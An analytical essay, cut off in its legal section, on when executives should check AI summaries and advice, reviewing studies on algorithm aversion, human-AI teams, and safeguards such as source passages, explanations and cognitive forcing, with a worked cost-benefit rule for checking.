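Suppose an executive has AI summaries of twelve board papers and needs three hours to check each one against its source. Checking them all would take 36 hours, most of a working week, leaving her less time for customers, staff or the one decision that needs more thought. She already accepts much of other people's work without checking it. Few chief executives recalculate the finance department's figures, for example, and this is not usually considered bias.

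Her corrections might also make the advice less accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted people's health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than human judges did. This shows that human judgement can be a poor standard for correcting a machine. It doesn't show that a chatbot's advice is equally good, because the paper uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, including simple statistical models.

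### Do people reject good advice?

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out when people reject a better forecaster. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves, or by both, while a control group saw none.

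The model did better than people in all five studies. Its forecasts of students' success correlated at 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, because they had also seen its mistakes. Across the studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. People were reluctant to choose the model even in a task about airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

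Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but only one study found a similar loss for human forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues call this form of under-reliance algorithm aversion, though people may be less stubborn about it than the name suggests. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, their follow-up, reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

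Other experiments have found, on the contrary, that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, and the correct answer was 164. The average weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess towards the advice, was 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. So even people who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved, on average, less than halfway towards a nearly correct answer.

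The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, where nobody had seen the model perform, people chose it more often than a human forecaster. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that information about the algorithm persuaded many of them but did not change the minds of many others.

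People seldom notice what an AI summary leaves out, but they usually notice when a forecast is wrong. An executive could therefore keep trusting a poor summariser for years, yet abandon a good forecasting tool after one bad quarter.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made national security forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

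### When managers overruled a data-driven tool

Companies often let managers override automated decisions because managers may have information that the system lacks. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested whether such overrides increase profit at a retailer of car spare parts. The retailer's merchants, the managers responsible for its products, could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

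The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products, which presumably had longer sales records for the tool to learn from. A merchant who has heard mechanics talk about a new part may know about demand that does not yet appear in the sales data.

The retailer would therefore have done better to let merchants override the tool only for growing products than to allow or forbid all overrides. An executive could similarly distinguish between AI summaries, since she has more to add to a summary about a market she visited last month than to a routine monthly report on a stable product. However, the merchants were overruling a tool built on sales data, and a language model's summary can fail in ways unrelated to the product's age.

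This experiment is more useful than most for judging executives' decisions because it involved working managers and measured profit. But it covered only one retailer, and a merchant makes many similar decisions where an executive may make only one.

### A rule for deciding when to check

An executive should check AI advice when:

q × d × L > c

- q is the chance that the advice contains an error serious enough to change the decision.
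- d is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error.
- L is the loss that the company would avoid by correcting it.
- c is the cost of the check, including the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

The left side is the average saving from a check. Suppose a check catches 60% of serious errors, each error would cost $200,000, and a check costs $1,500.

| Chance of a serious error | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
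|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| 1.25% | $1,500 | $1,500 | Breaks even |
| 0.5% | $600 | $1,500 | No |

If q is 0.5%, an executive who skips the check will occasionally lose $200,000, but checking every time would cost her more on average. The rule therefore helps determine when a decision needs a check, which the definition of over-reliance leaves to judgement.

#### Checks can do harm

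The simple rule assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the research on algorithm aversion gives us reason to doubt. If f is the chance that a check leads someone to reject sound advice, and M is the cost of doing so, checking pays only when:

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × M

Suppose q is 5% and M is also $200,000. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound advice, these mistakes cost $3,800 on average, and the net benefit of checking falls from $4,500 to $700. At 3%, they cost $5,700, which is more than the $4,500 benefit. Opening the original report to look for a missing caveat is probably less likely to lead to this mistake than replacing a forecast on a hunch.

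#### Cheap checks

A full check is rarely the only option, and a quick check can be worthwhile even when a full one isn't. Suppose the executive's assistant spends 20 minutes searching a report for warnings about its main findings. If this costs $20 and catches 15% of serious errors, it saves an average of $150 even when q is only 0.5%.

### Why executives seldom know the error rate

The rule is easy to apply if you have the numbers, but q is hard to find. A vendor may advertise 98% accuracy, but that figure is usually an average over other people's documents. It may also count false statements but not omissions, and it won't distinguish a misspelt name from a missing warning that should stop a launch. A more basic difficulty, which Dell'Acqua notes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is that the right answer is often unknown. If a product fails, the cause might be the summary, the price, the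 timing or a competitor.

An executive could estimate q from her own checks, but she would need many of them. If she checked 100 summaries perfectly and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In the example above, checking is worthwhile at any rate over 1.25%, so she would need about 240 clean results to justify stopping.

Her checks also miss 40% of serious errors, which raises the number of checks needed to about 400. At $1,500 each they would cost $600,000, and at twelve summaries a month they would take almost three years. By then the company would probably have changed models, and she would have to start again. A large company could collect the evidence faster by pooling checks from many people, if those people checked similar documents.

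In Lee, Lee and colleagues' study of filings, ordinary summaries flipped about 24 more decisions per 100 than rereading the source did. If only one in ten of those extra flips were a costly mistake, q would be about 2.4%, and a $1,500 check would pay for itself on a $200,000 decision. But AI models made all of those decisions, and the one in ten is a guess, so this calculation is a reason not to assume that q is tiny, not an estimate of q.

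### When many decisions share one error

Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, each with a 0.5% chance of a $200,000 error. If 100 analysts each prepare one summary and their errors are unrelated, the company will usually make no errors or one. If one AI model instead prepares a market forecast that all 100 decisions rely on, there is a 0.5% chance that all 100 will be wrong. The average loss is $100,000 in both cases, but in the second the company loses either nothing or $20 million.

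Checking the shared forecast is far more valuable than checking any one decision, because one correction fixes them all. The check saves an average of $60,000 (0.005 × 0.6 × $20 million) and still costs $1,500. Yet each of the 100 managers might correctly conclude that a check isn't worth her while, and if none of them checks, the company remains exposed to an error in the forecast. A company should therefore decide whether to check an AI output by adding up the stakes of all the decisions that depend on it.

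The simple rule also treats one loss of $20 million as no worse than 100 scattered losses of $200,000 each. A company that could survive the scattered losses but not the single large one should check more than the rule suggests.

*Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes a failure in which pricing algorithms listed thousands of products at £0.01, costing many small vendors up to £100,000. A shop assistant might mislabel one product, but is unlikely to mislabel thousands before anyone notices.

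Shared errors also weaken the usual protections. A unanimous vote by five directors who read the same faulty summary is hardly better evidence than one director's opinion. A manager who asks the same model to check its own work may catch some errors, as Okumura's and Zyskind's follow-up questions did, but will tend to miss those caused by information the model lacks.

### Do people and AI do better together?

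*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person with an AI does better than either alone, as companies often assume. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

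One set of experiments in their data shows both patterns:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. In the checking rule, weaker judges have a lower d and a higher f.

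This is the best evidence that human review can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that managers should leave decisions to AI. The comparison picks the better performer, human or AI, after the results are in, while a manager must usually guess beforehand. When the two are about equally good, luck partly determines which one looks better, which makes the standard slightly too high. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between set options. When the task was to create something, the combination of human and AI did better than the better performer alone by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance.

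Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown.

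People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helps. The new evidence is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. It fits the results for the merchants, who added value on one group of products and reduced it on the others.

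*AutoAnalysis* is an example of accepting AI output with limited checks. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. If the agents had made errors in 5% of papers, a sample of 30 would have about a one in five chance of including none of those papers. The researchers also had an agent from a different family of models check the work, but warn that different families may make similar errors. They describe their checks as small and call for larger, independent ones.

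### Can a better AI make people check less well?

As an AI improves, q falls and checking becomes less worthwhile, so a better AI can lead to more serious errors in final decisions. In the $200,000 decision, checking is worthwhile if q is above 1.25%. With an AI that makes serious errors 2% of the time, the executive checks everything and catches 60% of the errors, which leaves serious errors in 0.8% of decisions. The company then buys a better AI with an error rate of 1.2%. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so she stops, and the share of decisions with a serious error rises from 0.8% to 1.2%.

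The company is still better off with the new AI. Each decision now costs an average of $2,400, down from $3,100 with the old one ($1,600 in errors and $1,500 for the check). A rise in errors after people stop checking therefore doesn't prove that they were wrong to stop. But people can stop too early, perhaps because the AI seems better than it is, or because checking takes up the executive's own evening while the company bears the loss from errors.

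#### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this problem, in which people make an effort only when they doubt the AI's advice enough to justify it. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He knew the answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was.

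| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

(The figures for recruiters with AI add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for those without it.)

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with the better system were "falling asleep at the wheel" and made worse decisions, but the evidence for worse decisions is much weaker. The one-percentage-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Only a score that also counted recruiters' confidence showed a larger gap, and its statistical significance was borderline.

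Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson and argues that the recruiters relied on their AI too little. Those with the better system scored 74%, but would have scored about 85% if they had simply accepted its advice. For every 100 applications, they must have introduced at least ten more errors than they corrected. Even the recruiters who knew that their system was right over 99% of the time got about 15% of applications wrong, and they could have avoided nearly all of these errors by following its advice.

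Collins's argument is persuasive for this task, where recruiters had no information that the AI lacked and performed worse than the better systems. Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that anyone who makes an effort gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. His concern applies better where a careful person can reliably find the error. The executive with the market report can do so, because anyone who reads page 87 will learn that the trial was free.

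Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two systems differed in several words as well as in the percentages, so it isn't clear what recruiters were responding to. He is more confident about the effect on time.

#### Losing practice

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. When a machine does most of a job, its operators are left to monitor it and handle whatever it can't do. They no longer practise the skills they will need when it fails, and monitoring is tiring. They therefore need more training than before to be ready for the rare times they have to step in.

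Bainbridge was writing about industrial automation, but an executive who reads only summaries also loses practice at reading the full reports. Suppose this halves her chance of catching an error, from 60% to 30%. The minimum error rate that justifies a check then doubles, from 1.25% to 2.5%, so under the rule she checks less often and loses still more practice. She may make the right choice for each decision, but after some years nobody in the company may be able to tell a good summary from a bad one.

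The rule leaves this out because it counts only the error each check might catch. Checking also keeps the checker in practice and gives the company more information about q. Both benefits carry over to later decisions, so some checks are worth making even when the chance of catching an error today would not justify the effort.

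## Which safeguards help people catch AI errors?

People accept fewer wrong answers from an AI when they can see the relevant source passages, or when they have to think before they see the answer. AI-written explanations add little on average and can make people accept more errors. Safeguards that lead people to reject more wrong answers often lead them to reject more right ones too. Researchers do not seem to have tested any of these safeguards on executives reading a summary.

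A safeguard can look effective just by making people more suspicious of AI answers in general, so a fair test counts the correct answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. It also measures how long the safeguard takes and whether people will put up with it.

Explanations, links to sources and confidence scores give the reader more information next to the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing changes when she has to think, training teaches her about the AI's errors, and accountability changes the personal consequences she faces if she misses one.

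### Explanations

An explanation gives the AI's reasons for its answer so that users can spot the flaw when the answer is wrong. This works only if they read the reasons critically and the flaw is visible in them.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of many experiments. In one comparison, with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI's answers and explanations did better than people who had no help, but some or all of that gain could come from the answers. A second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolated the effect of the explanations. People who had them did only slightly better than people who had just the AI's answers. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

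Explanations can help a lot in some cases even when their average effect is small. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without expertise looked for defects in pictures of electronic products. Those who saw explanations identified defective products more precisely than those who saw only the AI's verdict, and they were no slower (4.50 seconds per picture, compared with 4.61). A person doing this task can check the AI's reason by looking at the picture.

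Explanations may be useful only when they make advice easier to check. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Three paragraphs on why a product should succeed would not make the executive's check easier, because she would still have to open the market report. A note that the trial results are on pages 86 and 87 would make it easier. The written reasons in the MIT Solve experiment were more like the three paragraphs, and they did not improve screening.

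Explanations can also make people trust the AI more than they should. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of each recommendation. The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. People who saw the system as more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and those beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes.

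In this experiment, transparency reduced over-reliance directly but also seemed to increase it indirectly. The researchers controlled only whether people saw explanations, so the links with trust and responsibility are correlations. For example, someone who tends to follow an AI may also be more likely to say it is competent. Still, these opposing effects might help explain why adding explanations achieves so little on average.

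An explanation may also sound plausible but misdescribe what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. If the executive asks why a summary left out the free trial and the chatbot replies that the point was not material, she can't assume that the model ever assessed its importance.

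### Access to the source

In an experiment at Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person checked 15 answers to questions such as where the study took place and what its researchers recommended. The experimenters had planted errors in about 30% of the answers.

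One group of 54 could open and search the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a standard word-based search. The third saw an AI's explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
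| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

(The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of answers were wrong. The times are for correct judgements only.)

The three groups were about equally accurate, and the differences could be due to chance. But they made very different mistakes. People with the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with the passages were too strict. People with the passages also took over a quarter less time than people with the whole article.

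The study's design put the AI explanation at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Sometimes the model pointed out the error anyway. The 60% therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for a check, and a model told to look for errors might do much better. An executive who asks a chatbot why it recommends a launch is in a similar position, because she has asked for a justification.

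The best choice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept accepting and rejecting answers at the rates in the table, and the AI were wrong less than about 18% of the time, those given the AI explanation would make fewer mistakes overall than those given the whole article. They would still accept more of the AI's errors, so a company that loses far more from a false claim than from a needless correction should prefer the article even if the AI is fairly accurate.

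#### Lists and summaries

Irons and colleagues then separated short answers, such as a location, from lists and summaries. For short answers, the type of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, but they make sense, because a list of threats to an animal may draw on more of an article than three passages contain.

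An executive's brief consists mostly of lists and summaries, so the weaker result is the relevant one. The search also starts from what the AI wrote. If the brief says that trial customers used the product every week, a search for similar text would probably find page 87, where she would learn that they got it free. If the brief never mentions the 18-month licence, she has no sentence to search with. Passages can therefore help her catch false claims and some lost caveats, but they are a poor way to find facts the summary omits entirely.

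The experiment also measured the effect of sources on people who look at them. The researchers discarded a participant's answers on an article if the participant had opened none of the supporting material or too little of it. A link does not help an executive who never clicks it, so it is probably better to print the supporting passage next to the claim.

#### When a citation supports a wrong answer

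*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from professionals. The study tested 46 doctors in dermatology, most with at least four years of experience after training. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

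The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so the doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting all of its answers. They failed to correct 36% of their wrong answers when CORA was right, and gave up 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

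Their judgement of the sources made a large difference to both:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: corrected the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a source that seemed to support its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in about two cases out of three.

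That last figure is based on only 23 cases, and the study didn't assign sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, or that skipped the first answer, so it can't show whether either feature helped. It does show that experienced professionals can look at a source and still follow a wrong answer.

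The doctors judged that only about 61% of the cited sources supported CORA's answers, so citations are worth opening. But an accurate citation can mislead too. If the brief correctly cites page 86 for the claim that trial customers used the product every week, the executive can check that page and still miss the warning on the next one.

Other research favours sources over explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance. But sources may also discourage follow-up questions, which can draw out caveats that the model omitted. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask such questions.

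### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice. Doctors use versions of these, such as checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. The idea is that people who have begun to form their own view will compare the AI's answer with it, rather than just judge whether the answer sounds right.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 American online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

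Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
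| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

(The last row follows from the first two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.)

With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 64% without it. But forcing did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, apparently because they also did slightly worse when the AI was right. People who had no AI still did much better than either group on the questions where the AI was wrong. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong advice only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

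If the estimates in the last row are right, cognitive forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Below that, people lose more right answers than they gain by catching errors. The exact threshold is uncertain because the estimated loss is only about five points and may be due to chance. But a company with an accurate AI should be wary of applying cognitive forcing to every decision, unless accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

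Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a tool based on its managers' preferences might therefore choose the one that protects them least. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that making people wait 30 seconds works better than giving them a button.

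#### Who benefits least?

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding mental work. With forcing, high scorers followed 57% of wrong suggestions, down from 77%. Low scorers followed 37%, down from 50%, but that drop could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think and could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

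I think the evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, low scorers improved almost as much as high scorers at picking the right ingredient (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29%) and fell behind only on the complete decision. The researchers also tested the effect of forcing within each half of the sample, not whether it differed between the halves. One half can easily reach statistical significance when the other doesn't, even if the true effects are the same.

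Low scorers also followed fewer wrong suggestions than high scorers to begin with, but they made more mistakes of their own, so this was not a sign of better judgement.

#### Tests with language models

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used tasks that were closer to reading a business document than picking an ingredient is. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews, tidying up council meeting minutes and summarising a news story. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

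Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Participants who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than those who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore means only that it ranked first of four. A company can't conclude from this that asking the question is better than asking nothing.

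The paper's statistical model adds to the doubt. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it estimates that the assumptions question made people less accurate than no question. But the model ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the raw data. It also rates tasks with errors as easier than tasks without them, while the raw data show they were harder. Perhaps the model predicts inaccurate answers, not accurate ones as the paper says. If so, it would support the assumptions question, but only the researchers can confirm this.

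Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with another 12 people may be more useful to a company. Both kinds of question often led them to return to the source material, including people who had hardly looked at it before. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. A question that makes an executive open the market report could help her more than one that makes her think harder about the summary.

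#### Can an executive answer first?

Executives can't easily give their own answer before reading an AI summary, because until they read it they have nothing to base an answer on. The doctors and online workers had the question or picture in front of them.

Before she opens the summary, she can write down the questions it has to answer. For the product launch, she might ask whether customers will pay, what permission the company needs and what would make the launch fail. If the summary leaves out whether anyone paid during the trial, she has a reason to notice and knows what to search for in the report. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it would not help with a risk that she never thought to ask about.

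### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score is meant to direct attention to the summaries most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 summaries contain a serious error and the system marks 20 as doubtful. If those 20 include four of the five with errors, an executive who checks only the marked summaries has a chance to catch most of the errors. But if the marks are unrelated to accuracy, they will include only one of the five on average, and she may trust the other 80 more than she should.

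In the experiment on meals, some participants saw the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. But the confidence came from a simulated AI, so the result is only weak evidence of how a well-calibrated score would work.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with advice from a language model. The experiment tested a permanent warning, highlighting of low-confidence words, and answers that implied a conclusion without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but none generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after making a poor choice. Wording may help a little. *Is That Clear?* cites a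 finding that people rely less on answers that express uncertainty in the first person, though relying less is an improvement only when the answer is wrong.

Highlighting also can't reveal a warning that the summary left out, since it only marks doubtful words in the text. A single score for the whole summary is not much better, because the executive would not know whether the score accounts for omissions or where to look for them.

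### Training on known errors

People can learn how reliable a system is by seeing it fail. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. But more checking does not guarantee fewer mistakes, and Parasuraman and Manzey's later review concluded that training did not prevent automation bias.

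Feedback has a similar effect with chatbots, as Shaw and Nave's results also suggested. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper warns that such feedback may be rare, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, and the consequences of advice can take a long time to appear.

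But people who learn how often an AI is wrong may still not know which of its answers are wrong. The same paper found no sign that people were using subtler clues to tell true advice from false. Suppose a manager learns that her AI is right 90% of the time, so she accepts 90% of its answers at random. If she fixes every wrong answer she rejects but replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one, she will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90% if she had accepted everything.

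Training for executives should therefore teach them what the errors look like. Learning to use the tool well was not enough for the BCG consultants. A company could keep old summaries in which someone found a serious omission, and have managers compare them with the original reports to find it. They would learn, for instance, to ask who paid when a summary mentions a successful trial. Nobody seems to have tested training on faulty business summaries. A company that tries it should also include some good summaries, because using only faulty ones may teach people to reject everything.

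### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it, but the evidence on accountability from Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues is mixed. In their cockpit study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

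The difference may be because professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. The same may be true of executives, who answer to a board and sometimes to shareholders, so reminding them that they are responsible for a launch may not help much.

Making someone responsible for checking the summary might catch more errors than making them responsible for the outcome. A launch's outcome may take two years to emerge and has many possible causes, whereas a colleague can ask the next day which page the trial results came from. This might also counter the shift of responsibility to the AI that Matschak and colleagues observed. But the check could become a formality, with someone signing a form to say they opened the report. It would be better to ask them for something they could get only by reading it, such as the strongest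 evidence against the launch.

### Which safeguards suit an executive brief?

The most practical first step is to print the supporting passage beside each important claim. At the 33 seconds per answer that Irons and colleagues measured, checking 20 claims would take about 11 minutes, though business claims may take longer. Because these passages do little to expose omissions, the executive should also write her questions beforehand, and someone should search the original for warnings the brief leaves out. This is consistent with Romeo and Conti's review, which recommends designs that get people to verify answers themselves over designs that merely explain more.

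Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A company can also improve the brief before anyone reads it by using better prompts or auditing rival summaries, but researchers have tested these methods only with AI models as the readers.

| Safeguard | Effect on errors | Cost | Use in an executive brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested on professionals** | | | |
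| Own answer first, then the AI's answer with sources | Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but sources that seemed to support wrong answers misled them | Time to read the sources | Yes, if the reader opens the sources |
| Written reasons for a recommendation | MIT Solve screeners chose no better than with the recommendation alone | About 1,000 words to read per application | Not as a safeguard |
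| Accountability | No significant change when researchers imposed it on pilots, but fewer errors among students | Little, unless it becomes a formality | Yes, for the check as well as the outcome |
| **Tested only on the public or students** | | | |
| Source passages | About 19% of wrong answers accepted and 16% of right ones rejected | 33 seconds per answer | Yes, for claims in the brief, but not to find omissions |
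| AI explanation that defends the answer | About 60% of wrong answers accepted and 2% of right ones rejected | 25 seconds per answer | No |
| Answering first, waiting or asking to see the advice | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64%, with no clear gain in overall accuracy | Up to 30 seconds' wait, and a more complex system | Only if the reader has other evidence to think about |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | No clear gain over asking nothing | Some mental effort | Possibly, if they send the reader to the source |
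| Confidence scores | No clear gain over an explanation | Very little | Not until the company knows that they track errors |
| Warnings and highlighted words | Less over-reliance in some cases, but generally no better at telling good advice from bad | Very little | Of little use against omissions |
| Experience of errors, or feedback | More checking, and reliance that matches the AI's accuracy | Training time, and cases with known answers | Yes, using old summaries with known faults |
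| **Merely proposed** | | | |
| Writing down questions before reading | Unknown | A few minutes | Yes, for important decisions |
| Cognitive forcing only where it is likely to help | Unknown | Requires predicting where errors will matter | Yes, with the stakes as a rough guide |
| A live display of how much AI text a writer has reused | Unknown (Welzel and Vincent tried it on four people) | Special software | Only for staff who write the brief |

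## What do company rules and the law require of decision-makers?

Directors may rely on work that other people have prepared, but they remain responsible for the decisions they base on it. Courts in Australia, Britain and Delaware do not seem to have ruled on whether an AI summary counts as work that directors can rely on. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias, but its rules on human oversight will not cover most summaries that executives read. Companies therefore have to write most of their own rules. Deloitte Australia already had such rules when it gave the Australian government a report containing AI-generated errors in 2025.

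### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Deloitte won a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The main question was whether the rules coded into the system could be traced to law and policy, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The department released Deloitte's report on 14 August 2025. Eight days later, the Australian Financial Review reported that Deloitte had cited works that did not exist.

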